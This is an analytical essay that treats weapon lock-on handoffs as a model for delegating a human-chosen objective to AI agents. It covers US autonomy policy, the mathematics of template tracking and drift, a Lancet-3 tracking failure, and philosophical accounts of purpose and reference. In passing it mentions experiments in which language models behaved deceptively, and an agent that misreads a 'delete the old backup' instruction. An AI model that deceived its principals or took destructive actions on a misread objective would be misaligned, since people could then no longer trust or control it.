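# Lock-on handoff as a model for delegating a human-chosen objective to an autonomous executor

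## What a lock-on handoff is, and why it counts as delegation

In a lock-on handoff, a person picks out an object, usually on a screen, and hands it off to a machine. The machine forms its own record of the object and, from some moment on, steers by that record, whether or not the person is still looking. Guided missiles have worked this way for decades, and some small armed drones do too. A harmless example is a camera drone that follows a chosen skier down a slope.

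Lock-on handoff is interesting outside weapons because it is about as simple as delegation to a machine gets: a person chooses an objective and a machine carries it out. AI agents, meaning software built on language models that works through a task over many steps, also take an objective from a person and pursue it, often unwatched. In both cases one can ask whether the machine's record still identifies what the person meant, whether the machine is now following a feature that merely tends to accompany it, and how much of what the person wanted was conveyed with the objective. No established theory connects missiles to language models. The comparison is an argument that draws on weapons policy, computer vision, philosophy and AI research, and a reader can accept some parts of it and reject others.

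### One handoff, step by step

An operator is watching video of a grey truck beside a barn. At this point everything depends on what she sees and what she knows. She may know that the truck left a depot an hour ago, or that people live in the house behind the barn.

She draws a box around the truck on her screen. The box is the designation, and the truck itself is the referent. The tracker, the software that finds the object again in each new image, receives only the patch of image inside the box and its position, without any of her background knowledge. From these it computes a representation, a stored description of the patch that it can compare with later images. The tracker has a lock once it holds this representation and is following whatever matches it. The box on her screen then moves with the truck.

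Next, the operator confirms the lock by checking that the box is on the right object. She can see that the box is on the truck at that moment, but she can't see what the tracker stored. It might have stored the truck's outline, or the hard edge between a bright roof and the shadow next to it, and she couldn't tell which until the truck moved.

The handoff is the moment after which the pursuit depends on the machine's representation of the target and no longer on the operator's perception. She may keep watching, and on some systems she can still call the machine off, but the pursuit would continue even if she shut her eyes. US policy draws a similar line. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, such as by laser or wire. An operator who steers the munition all the way to the target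 is still the one identifying it, so there is no handoff to regulate.

After the handoff, the machine looks for the best match in each new picture and steers towards it, so it pursues whatever matches. If the truck drives under some trees and a similar truck comes out on the other side, the machine can start following the second truck without detecting that its objective has changed.

The order of these steps can vary. With lock-on before launch, the seeker (the sensor and software in a munition that find an object and home in on it) locks on before the munition leaves, so the operator can check the lock before she releases anything. With lock-on after launch, the munition leaves for the object's expected location, and the seeker switches on and searches for a match along the way. The operator has chosen an object, but she has no lock to check at release. Some munitions send a picture back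 in flight, so she can check the lock then if the radio link holds.

The handoff has spread to small drones, which are much cheaper. Ukrainian pilots fly many of their attack drones through a live video link, which jamming tends to break on the last stretch of the flight. Some of the drones therefore carry tracking software. The pilot marks an object while the video is still good, and the software keeps the drone on course for it after the video is lost. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using this software in combat, though their pilots flew far more drones by hand all the way.

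The missile engineers' terms "lock-on before launch" and "lock-on after launch" fit these drones badly, because the pilot gets a lock long after launch but can still look at it before handing over control. The important distinction for delegation is whether the lock comes before the handoff, giving a person a chance to see it, or only after.

### Who selected the target

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in target selection and engagement decisions, not on technological sophistication.

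A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the targets she has selected, time the shot and steer the final approach. It still counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which individuals or groups to engage. Under the directive, a group must be a specific set of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a type, such as a model of tank. An operator who releases a weapon against "anything of this type" has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, however precisely she describes the type.

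Whether a weapon is labeled autonomous or semi-autonomous affects the approval it needs. An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, with some exceptions, mostly for defensive systems that an operator supervises. A weapon with only semi-autonomous modes does not need this review.

Lock-on before launch clearly fits the semi-autonomous definition. Lock-on after launch is harder to classify, and the Department of Defense covers it in a separate clause. "Fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions count as semi-autonomous if their users follow tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" of a particular result: once the seeker switches on, its acquisition basket should hold no targets except ones an operator has chosen. The acquisition basket is the region in which the seeker can find something to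 home in on.

This is an odd kind of selection. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group for engagement, and a seeker that switches on in flight and settles on one object does something very like that. Under the clause, the operator still counts as having selected the target, because she knew what was there and chose when and where to release the weapon. The seeker finds the object she chose because nothing else nearby matches. If a second truck of the same shape enters the basket, the seeker cannot distinguish it from the one she chose.

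The word "maximize" also sets no minimum probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten other vehicles in the district would match equally well, and that each has an independent 2% chance of being in the basket when the seeker activates. The chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Good procedures may have already lowered that figure from a much higher one, and may be unable to lower it further. The munition would still be semi-autonomous. Other provisions do affect this figure, particularly the testing rules, which aim to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but the munition's category doesn't depend on it.

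The clause has a reasonable defence. The policy requires human judgment over the use of force, which the Congressional Research Service explains as broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. An operator who carefully chooses the place and moment has exercised that judgment. This seems right as an account of who is responsible, but it leaves open which object the seeker's representation picks out, which matters more for the comparison with AI agents.

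The definitions may be about to change. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by the White House on 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had been publicly reported by early October, so the January 2023 text remains the one to work from. The law requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it, but the committees may learn of a change well before the public does.

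The memorandum gives few hints. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but its main theme is faster adoption. Proposals from outside the government differ. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for tightening the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the AI software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system itself. In a June 2026 letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards on both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons protect civilians in host nations.

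In April the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which may indicate where practice is heading. Bloomberg News reviewed the new text, and its story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that the doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If the shift did happen, it would fundamentally change the handoff described above, because a person who only monitors has not designated anything, and the machine would no longer be pursuing a human-chosen objective.

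### Whether it is delegation

Delegating ordinarily means giving another party a task and the authority to carry it out on one's behalf. AI researchers have tried to define delegation more exactly, and how well a lock-on fits depends on which definition is used.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed a theory of delegation for software agents in 1998. On their account, one agent delegates to another when it needs or wants some action by the other and includes that action in its own plan. A lock-on meets this test if we use "agent" loosely enough to include a seeker. The operator's plan includes the machine's pursuit, and without it there would be no point in drawing the box. If anything, the test is too easy to meet, since an equally loose use of "agent" would mean that a person who sets an alarm clock delegates the job of waking her.

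Their distinction between closed and open delegation is more useful. In closed delegation, the principal (the person who chooses the objective and delegates it) also fixes the steps. In open delegation, the principal fixes a result, or only part of the task, and the executor (the machine or AI agent that carries out the objective) chooses the steps. An AI agent told to find a cheap flight to Lisbon works under open delegation because it chooses the websites, the search terms and the order of the steps.

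A lock-on handoff fixes the machine's method but leaves open which thing in the world the machine treats as the chosen object. The operator chooses the object but does not dictate each turn. Engineers settled the rule that produces the turns (find the best match, steer towards it) before she sat down, perhaps years earlier, and she may have only a rough idea of it. With every new picture, the machine's representation of the object determines again which thing it follows, so an executor with no freedom over its method can still end up with the wrong referent.

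In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define intelligent delegation much more strictly, as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition requires clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some way for the parties to establish trust. They normally exclude jobs that a subroutine could handle, calling these "rudimentary outsourcing", which still requires care but is far more limited in scope.

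Part of this definition fits a lock-on. The operator allocates a task, and the machine gains a narrow authority to carry on without asking. The design and operating procedures set boundaries, and trust rests on testing before anyone fields the weapon. Responsibility does not pass to the machine. Under the Department of Defense's own principles, its personnel remain responsible for the use of AI, and the White House memorandum holds commanders accountable. A seeker could not take on either responsibility or accountability anyway. Clarity of intent fits least, because the box shows which object to pursue but not why the operator wants it pursued or what should make the machine stop.

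By this standard a lock-on is rudimentary outsourcing. That result is slightly awkward, because a threshold that depends on complexity puts one of the gravest things a person can hand to a machine in the same class as sorting a list. Tomašev and colleagues also list other characteristics on which tasks differ. A lock-on is low in complexity and duration, like a subroutine, but it is about as high as a task can be in criticality, the severity of the consequences if the task goes wrong. Nobody can undo the result, and Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for irreversible tasks.

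A lock-on seems better described as delegation in the ordinary sense, and in Castelfranchi and Falcone's, with most of the richer features missing. Their absence also makes it a useful model. Economists and organisation theorists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which an agent given a task has its own motives and may withhold information or bend the task to suit them. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which language models behaved deceptively. A seeker has no motives, so when it homes in on the wrong truck, the explanation has to lie in the designation, the representation, or something the principal left out. An AI agent might fail in the same ways, whatever its motives.

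An AI agent can also go wrong by reading an instruction in an unexpected way, or through something that could fairly be called a motive. A seeker does not help explain either failure, partly because it cannot object to an instruction. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a delegatee carries out without critical deliberation. A seeker's zone covers every instruction, whereas a soldier ordered to follow the grey truck would at least radio back on noticing a red cross on its side.

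### The parts of a handoff

A lock-on and a task for an AI agent have the same five parts, but the parts are easier to tell apart in the lock-on.

| Part | In a lock-on | In a task for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The operator who chooses the object | The user who writes the instruction |
| Designation | A box or click on the image | A name, a file path, a description of the result |
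| Referent | The particular truck in the field | The account, file or state of affairs that the words pick out |
| Representation | The tracker's stored description of the image patch | Whatever the model has computed from the instruction and its surroundings |
| Executor | The munition or drone | The agent, with the tools it can use |

The principal makes the designation and can often see the referent, but she usually doesn't see the representation, which is the only information about the target that a seeker has after the handoff.

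## What the machine latches on to

The simplest trackers represent the target as a copy of the pixels inside the operator's box, which computer vision researchers call a template. These researchers have published on template tracking since the Lucas-Kanade algorithm of 1981, typically using test videos of cars or faces. The makers of military seekers publish far less, and their software may well differ. But the civilian algorithms are simple enough to work through by hand, and they show how a tracker can score a perfect match while locked on to the wrong object.

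### From a box to a best match

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. When the operator draws her box, the software copies the numbers inside it as a template. When the next image arrives, the software compares the template with many positions around the object's last known position and scores each one by how closely the numbers match. It takes the position with the best score as the object's new location.

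One widely used score is normalised correlation. Let T_i be the brightness of pixel i in the template, I_i the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the patch under test, and T̄ and Ī the average brightness of each. Then

r = Σ(T_i − T̄)(I_i − Ī) / √[ Σ(T_i − T̄)² × Σ(I_i − Ī)² ]

The subtraction removes differences in overall brightness, and the division removes differences in contrast, so a passing cloud has little effect on the score. A patch with exactly the template's pattern of light and dark scores 1, an unrelated patch scores about 0, and a photographic negative of the template scores −1.

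Suppose a template has only four pixels, with the values (9, 1, 9, 1). In the next image, the true object has turned, so its pixels now have the values (7, 3, 5, 5). A similar object nearby has the values (8, 2, 8, 2).

| Patch | Values | Values minus their average | Correlation with template | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 9, 1, 9, 1 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| True object, turned | 7, 3, 5, 5 | 2, −2, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 40 |
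| Lookalike | 8, 2, 8, 2 | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 1.00 | 4 |

For the true object, the top of the fraction is 8 + 8 + 0 + 0 = 16 and the bottom is √64 × √8, about 22.6, which gives 0.71. For the lookalike, both top and bottom are 48, which gives a perfect score of 1, so the tracker follows the lookalike. The last column shows another common score, for which lower is better. It also favours the lookalike, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the error.

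The score of 1.00 correctly measures how closely a patch resembles the stored template, but an operator who sees it on her screen will probably read it as the likelihood that the box is on her truck. Trackers work because the box is usually on the target when the match is close. Here the score is 1.00 and the box is not on her truck, although no part of the tracker is broken.

Some obvious safeguards don't help in this example. If the designer makes the tracker report a lost lock whenever the best score falls below 0.8, it will report one when the true object is alone in view, but will still accept the lookalike. A check that warns the operator when two patches score almost equally also fails, because 1.00 and 0.71 are too far apart to trigger it.

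Position is more useful. Real trackers usually search near the target's last location, and many also predict where it should be from its recent movement, so they never score a lookalike on the far side of the field. This works well until the two objects pass close to each other, or until the target disappears behind trees and the tracker has to widen its search.

### Keeping the template up to date

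The true object scored badly because the template still held its old appearance. Refreshing the template as the object changes keeps it from going stale, but also lets errors in. *The Template Update Problem* (Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker, 2004) noted that researchers had given very little attention to how a tracker should update its template.

In the conference version of the paper, published a year earlier, Matthews and colleagues tried both approaches on a 972-image video of a car. With a fixed template, the tracker lost the car after image 312. When they instead replaced the whole template after every image with whatever lay at the tracked position, the template drifted off the car sooner, by about image 200.

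Drift comes from errors too small to notice. Each match is slightly off, perhaps by a fraction of a pixel. The software copies its new template from that position, and the next match starts from there. In an invented example, if every update moved the template a tenth of a pixel in the same direction, it would be 20 pixels off after 200 images. *A Template-Drift-Resistant Object Tracking Algorithm* (Pan, Hu and Zhang, 2009) describes how the target eventually slides out of the template and background objects gradually fill it. The match score gives little warning, because the software took the template from almost the same spot one image ago.

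A gentler method blends the old template with the patch that the tracker has just followed. With an update rate of 0.1, each new template is 90% the old template and 10% the new patch. After n images, the patch that the operator put her box around makes up 0.9^n of the template. That share falls below 10% at the 22nd image, which takes less than three-quarters of a second at 30 images a second.

Blending can greatly help the tracker stay on the right object. Suppose the tracker in the example had stayed on the true object for 22 images after the object turned. The template would have become roughly (7.2, 2.8, 5.4, 4.6), which scores 0.98 against the object's new appearance and only 0.82 against the lookalike. The lookalike could then drive past without the tracker switching to it.

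But suppose the tracker follows the lookalike for the same 22 images. The correlation with the lookalike stays at 1.00 and the true object's score stays at 0.71, while the sum of squared differences between template and lookalike falls from 4 to about 0.04, a hundredfold improvement by that measure. The same rule that would have kept the tracker on the true object has removed most of the remaining evidence of the error.

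Matthews and colleagues' solution is to keep the original template as well. The tracker first finds the object with the latest template, then adjusts the result to line up with the original. This adjustment should be small. If it is large, something has probably gone wrong, and the tracker does not update the template for that image. With this correction, the tracker followed the car through all 972 images.

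The software searches for the best alignment in small steps from a starting guess, and it can get stuck at a poor match if the guess is bad. That is why a fixed original had failed on the same video. In the corrected method, the latest template supplies a good guess, and the original then determines the exact position. Matthews and colleagues tested this by displacing the starting position at random, 50 times for each image, and the corrected method recovered the right position far more often than the fixed template did. They reported detailed results for only one car video, though they described those results as typical.

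In a handoff, the original template is the only one that comes directly from the person's designation. Going back to it limits how far later errors can make the tracker drift. This doesn't help much when the object turns to show a side the original never recorded, because the two can no longer be lined up. If the operator's box included part of the barn, every correction will also pull the tracker back towards the barn.

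Updating can also make a representation more specific. Matthews and colleagues ran a related method on video of a driver's face, starting with a general model of faces that they had built without any pictures of him. By the end, the model had adapted to him and mostly represented changes in lighting, with almost none of the variation between people. A tracker can therefore start with a model of a type and end with something close to a model of whichever individual it followed while adapting.

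With all these methods, when the patch in the box starts to look different, either the object has changed its appearance or the box has moved to something else. An update is right in the first case and harmful in the second, but appearance alone often isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Trackers that learn what to compare

Modern trackers usually compare learned features rather than raw brightness. A neural network extracts these features from each patch after training on many videos in which people have marked the same object from frame to frame. Because the training videos show objects turning, changing shape and passing through shadow, the features tend to stay stable under those changes. This kind of tracker would probably have no trouble with the truck that turned.

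Meta's SAM 2, a promptable segmentation model from 2024, accepts a click, a box or a rough outline on one image, finds the object's exact boundary, and follows that boundary through the video. It keeps the image the user marked and several recent ones in memory, instead of a single template. This is similar to keeping the original template, but the network learns how much weight to give each stored image. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, also accepts a short phrase such as "red umbrella" and marks every matching object in the scene.

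Lookalikes are still a problem. In *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2025), Videnovic, Lukezic and Kristan tested trackers on videos they had collected in which similar objects appear near the target. SAM 2.1, an improved release of SAM 2, got an overall quality score of about 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. They then gave the model a second memory, reserved for images in which it had told the target apart from a lookalike, and the score rose to about 0.69. Most of the gain came from staying on the right object in about 94% of the images, up from about 89%. The accuracy of the outlines hardly changed.

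The modified memory gets part of its benefit from information that the standard model computes and then discards. SAM 2 proposes several outlines for each image and keeps the one it rates highest. When a rejected outline covers a quite different region, a rival object is probably nearby, and the modified tracker uses this as a cue to store the scene.

These models reduce the errors considerably, but they make it harder for the operator to find out what the machine has latched on to. An engineer could print the four-pixel template and see why the lookalike matched better. A segmentation model's memory consists of many thousands of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether the model has stored the truck, its load or the contrast between the truck and the snow.

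### A lock that ended in debris

The Lancet-3 is a Russian loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area before it dives. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage, published in late January 2024, of a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then diverting at the last minute and striking a pile of debris. The institute presents this as one of several reported glitches in the drone's lock-on mode during late 2023 and early 2024.

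The footage can't confirm the cause, but this looks like a real case of the four-pixel example. As the drone came close and the view changed, something in the debris may have matched the tracker's representation of the vehicle better than the vehicle itself did, and the machine may have followed that match.

The video is evidence of where the drone went and what appeared on the operator's screen, but it does not record the template, the scores or which system was steering. Drift could have produced the same dive if the template had slowly filled with the ground around the vehicle. A steering fault could also have produced it while the tracker was still correctly on the vehicle, as could an operator who took back control and flew badly.

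It isn't even certain that the tracker was steering the drone. In *The revolution that wasn't*, an article for Breaking Defense, Freedberg (2024) reports that David Hambling, a journalist who had studied many Lancet videos, often saw a box that moved with the target and the words "target locked". Such a display requires some form of object recognition, but no one can tell from video alone whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for a human pilot. If it was only highlighting the target, no handoff took place and the pilot was the one who missed.

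Hambling also noticed that the box and the message had disappeared from videos in the weeks before he wrote, and he concluded that the Russians had released the software too early and recalled it. The disappearance is consistent with a widespread fault, but also with a new screen layout or a decision to stop publishing the display. Freedberg reports that Hambling's conclusion was impossible to confirm. He also quotes Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who had said that the Lancet's advertised ability to identify and engage targets by itself was unverified.

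The evidence that lock-on was unreliable in general is somewhat better. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years described the technology in May 2025 as still "raw" and mentioned trouble with moving targets. Euromaidan Press, summarising an article in Forbes, adds that most small attack drones carry low-resolution cameras, which limits what the software can do. So a tracking error is a reasonable guess about the January footage. To check this, an investigator would need the drone's own log, with the stored representation and its scores for the last few seconds.

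Suppose such a log existed and showed a high match score until the drone hit the debris. An investigator could then say exactly what the software had computed. She might still not know whether to describe the drone as pursuing the vehicle and making a mistake, or as pursuing whatever matched and succeeding.

### Whether a seeker has a purpose

Philosophers and scientists were arguing about target-seeking machines in the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to show that purpose is a respectable scientific concept and that some machines have it. The paper grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing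 the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be.

Rosenblueth and colleagues look only at what an object does in relation to its surroundings and ignore how it works inside. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition that correlates the object in some definite way with something else, as when a torpedo reaches a ship. A clock fails this test because, although someone built it for a purpose, its hands aren't heading for any final condition. A gun fails too, since a person can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes, and they call such machines intrinsically purposeful.

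Negative feedback explains how this is possible. The machine measures the error, the gap between its present state and the goal, and acts to shrink it. To do that, it needs signals from the goal. Sometimes these come only at the start, as when a snake strikes too fast to correct itself on the way. In other cases they keep arriving, which works better if the goal moves. But a machine that corrects too strongly swings past its goal, then swings back further, and may miss altogether, much as some patients with damage to the cerebellum spill a glass of water on the way to their mouths.

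A lock-on seeker fits this account very well. It measures how far the match lies from the centre of its view and turns to reduce the distance. If Rosenblueth and colleagues are right, the seeker literally has a purpose.

The purpose is less clear. Light from the lookalike reaches the camera, the tracker computes a score of 1.00, and the machine turns towards the lookalike. If the goal is whatever sends the signals that guide the machine, then the goal changed from the truck to the lookalike at the switch, even though the template, the software and the operator's wishes stayed the same. On this reading, the machine made no mistake when it turned towards the lookalike.

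Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the paper on many points. He complained, for instance, that on its definition a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. His most lasting objection was that people can seek what does not exist. Someone can spend a lifetime hunting for a buried treasure that was never there. No signals come from the treasure, and no final condition relates the hunter to it in space or time, yet the hunter's purpose is plainly to find it.

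The objection also applies to seekers. Suppose a mistaken report leads an operator to send a lock-on-after-launch munition to a field to find a truck that was never there. The seeker switches on and scans the empty field. It seems natural to say it is looking for the truck, even though there is no truck for it to be correlated with.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They wrote that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper, but they kept its main idea, that purpose is a relation between a system and its surroundings which an observer can study in the same way for people, animals and machines. They did revise their classification to allow that a passive object such as a compass needle could behave purposefully.

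Counting more things as purposeful does not by itself explain how something can search for an object that isn't there. The most promising answer is probably to treat the goal as a condition to bring about, without requiring that the goal object exist. The seeker in the empty field then has a purpose, because it is doing what would, in other circumstances, bring it to something that matched. But that purpose is to reach *something that matches*, which any sufficiently similar truck would satisfy, and the description no longer specifies the particular truck the operator had in mind.

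Taylor accepted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties. He held that purposes depend on desires and beliefs. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. The treasure hunter's goal then comes from what he believes and wants, so the treasure need not exist. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This seems right about much ordinary talk of seekers, where people say that the munition is after the truck because they know that the operator was.

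Later philosophers tried to improve on the 1943 definition by requiring that a goal-directed system be able to reach the same end state by many routes and return to its course after a disturbance. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects that a marble in a bowl does this too, since it rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. He argues that each further condition he considers for excluding marbles and pendulums either lets in a slightly more complicated pendulum or shuts out a genuine case. He attributes these failures to the attempt to define goals without reference to value.

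Bedau also makes a more relevant objection in passing. If a system's goal is whatever state it persistently returns to, then a broken system has the wrong goal. We would ordinarily say that it has the right goal but is failing to reach it. A tracker whose template has drifted on to the barn will return to the barn after every disturbance, so on the behavioural definition the barn is its goal and it is working well.

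### Flies, or small dark moving things

Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty when they tried to explain how a brain state can represent something. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some nerve fibres in a frog's eye respond strongly when a small dark object moves across its view. In a pond such objects are mostly insects, and the frog snaps at them. It will also snap at a small pellet that an experimenter moves past it. One can say that the detector represents flies and the frog was wrong about the pellet, or that it represents small dark moving things and the frog made no error.

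In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in terms of reliable correlation. Roughly, on his account, a state represents whatever its presence guarantees. But anything else that can trigger the state weakens the guarantee. If both flies and pellets trigger the detector, its firing guarantees only that there is a fly or a pellet. The detector then represents the disjunction "fly or pellet", so firing at a pellet is no longer an error. The same reasoning applies to every false alarm, so the detector can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor, who made the difficulty famous in *Psychosemantics* (1987), called it the disjunction problem.

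A template shows this problem in a simple form. Both (9, 1, 9, 1) and (8, 2, 8, 2) give a score of 1.00, as does every other patch with the same pattern. If the template represents whatever produces a high score, it represents "the truck or anything that looks sufficiently like it", so a tracker that follows a lookalike is tracking correctly.

Dretske himself answered that a state's content becomes fixed during a period of learning. A teacher makes sure that only the right things trigger the state, and if anything else triggers it once the learning is over, that counts as an error. The operator's confirmation of the lock resembles such a period. For those few seconds the box contains only the truck, so one might say that the template represents the truck from then on.

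Fodor objected that this line is arbitrary. Had a pellet turned up during the lessons, it would have triggered the state too, so the pupil was learning to detect flies or pellets all along. The same objection applies to the lock. If the lookalike had been in the box, the tracker would have locked on to it just as readily, and the template would have been almost the same. Those few seconds are special because the operator was attending to one truck, which is a fact about her rather than the tracker.

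Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct uses and not the other way round. A horse seen on a dark night may make someone think "cow", but only because cows make that person think "cow". If cows stopped prompting the thought, horses would too, but cows would still prompt it even if horses never did. The proposal handles this case fairly well but, as Fodor recognised, is less satisfactory for the frog. The frog snaps at flies because it snaps at small dark things, so the proposal implies that its detector represents small dark things. By the same reasoning, a template would represent a pattern of light and dark.

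### An answer from function

Ruth Millikan's answer, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and "Biosemantics" (1989), begins with what a thing is for. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because the pumping done by past hearts explains why hearts exist now. A heart that stops still has this function but is failing to perform it. Function therefore provides a standard that a thing can fall short of, which correlation did not.

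Millikan works out what a representation is about by looking at the parts of the system that use it. The frog's tongue and stomach use the detector's signal, and their function is to feed the frog. In the frog's ancestors, they did this only when the small dark thing was food. So the signal represents food, and it is false when the frog swallows a pellet. The detector could be wrong most of the time and its signal would still represent food, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg even though most never reach one.

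Applied to a tracker, this gives the answer most people want, which is that a tracker following the lookalike is failing, whatever its score. Engineers built the tracker, and armies bought it, to stay on the object the operator marked. The steering uses the tracker's output and does its job only if that output is the marked object's location.

The comparison with the frog seems to have a gap, because evolution gave the frog a detector for a *kind* of thing, and any fly will do, whereas the operator wants one particular truck. Millikan deals with this by arguing that some devices have functions that are relative to circumstances. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, so on a particular brown branch its function is to be that brown, even if no chameleon has ever been exactly that colour before. In the same way, the tracker's general function is to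 follow whatever was in the box, so once this truck has been in the box, the tracker's function is to follow this truck.

Critics doubt that function settles the matter. Fodor argued that the history of selection fits both descriptions of the frog equally well. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were flies, so a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small dark things would have eaten as much and left as many offspring. Millikan can reply that only one description explains why snapping helped, since the flies kept frogs alive by being nutritious, not by being dark.

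That reply accounts well for what the stomach needs, but Karen Neander, who also thinks that function determines content, looked at the detector itself and reached a different conclusion. The detector's job within the frog is to respond to things of a certain size, darkness and movement. If a healthy frog snapped at a pellet, a biologist who examined its detector would find nothing wrong. On Neander's account, the detector represents small, dark, moving things, so it has represented the pellet correctly and the frog was just unlucky.

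Both accounts appeal to function, but they reach opposite verdicts depending on which part of the system one considers. The same distinction applies to a tracker. The matching software's function is to find the patch with the highest score, and it did this perfectly with the lookalike, even though the whole system failed in its function of staying on the marked object. An engineer who tests only the software will therefore find no fault.

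A frog's functions come from its ancestors, without anyone having intended them, while a machine tracker's come, at least mainly, from the people who designed it and the person who uses it. If the truck is the tracker's real target only because these people meant it to be, this is close to Taylor's suspicion that human purposes had been brought in without acknowledgement. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for a standard of error that doesn't depend on evolutionary history, and find it in breakdowns of coordination among an organism's own goals and habits of action. That standard may suit infants and other animals, but a simple tracker has only one thing to do, so it has little to coordinate, and it follows the lookalike smoothly.

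It seems best to accept both the machine's description and the operator's as true, and to use them for different purposes. One needs to know what matches the machine's representation to predict where the munition will go, and what the operator designated to judge whether it went to the right place. The operator therefore sets the tracker's standard of error from outside, by drawing the box.

The phrase "whatever was in the box" identifies one thing only if the box held one thing. Her box around the truck also contained its cab, its load, a strip of mud and the shadow under the wheels.

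## How a designation picks out an object, and how it fails

Pointing a finger is ambiguous in the same way as drawing the operator's box, because there is always more than one thing in front of the finger. Philosophers of language have long asked what makes a gesture, a description or a name stand for one thing rather than another. Their examples involve people talking to each other, but they carry over to handoffs quite well, since a principal can designate an object in any of these ways. A click is a kind of pointing, a phrase typed to an AI agent is often a description, and an account number works much like a name.

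### Pointing, describing and naming

In "Dthat" (1978), David Kaplan imagines pointing, without turning round, at a place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has hung for years. He says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. But someone has swapped the picture for one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice president. Kaplan concludes that he has said something false about the picture of Agnew, because that is the picture he pointed at, even though he had Carnap's in mind.

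Kaplan later suggested, in "Afterthoughts" (1989), that when a speaker points at something he can see, his intention to point at it fixes the referent, and the gesture only makes that intention public. Suppose an operator is watching a truck, but her hand slips and the box lands on a barn. On Kaplan's later view, she may still have referred to the truck. The tracker will follow the barn whichever view is right, because it receives only the box.

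An operator who types in coordinates from an old file is more like Kaplan pointing at the wall behind him. She isn't looking at the object, so nothing she sees connects her intention to whatever is there now.

Keith Donnellan's "Reference and Definite Descriptions" (1966) distinguishes two uses of phrases such as "Smith's murderer". In the attributive use, someone who finds Smith's body and has no idea who killed him says "Smith's murderer is insane" and means whoever did it. In the referential use, someone who sees Jones behaving oddly at his trial for the murder says the same words and means Jones. The phrase then picks out Jones even if he is innocent. If Smith killed himself, the attributive remark is about nobody, but the referential one is still about Jones.

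Donnellan also applied the distinction to orders, which are close to delegation. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table" when there is no book on the table but there is one beside it. If she has a particular book in mind, the person fetching it can bring the one beside the table, which may well be the right one, and ask whether she meant it. But if she has only heard that somebody put a book on her antique table, where nothing should ever go, no other book will do, because she wants whatever book is on the table and has no particular one in mind.

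An AI agent told to "delete the old backup" can face the same problem. If the only backup is three days old, the same instruction could come from a user who meant that backup and described it carelessly, or from one who meant any backup that really is old, in which case there is nothing to delete.

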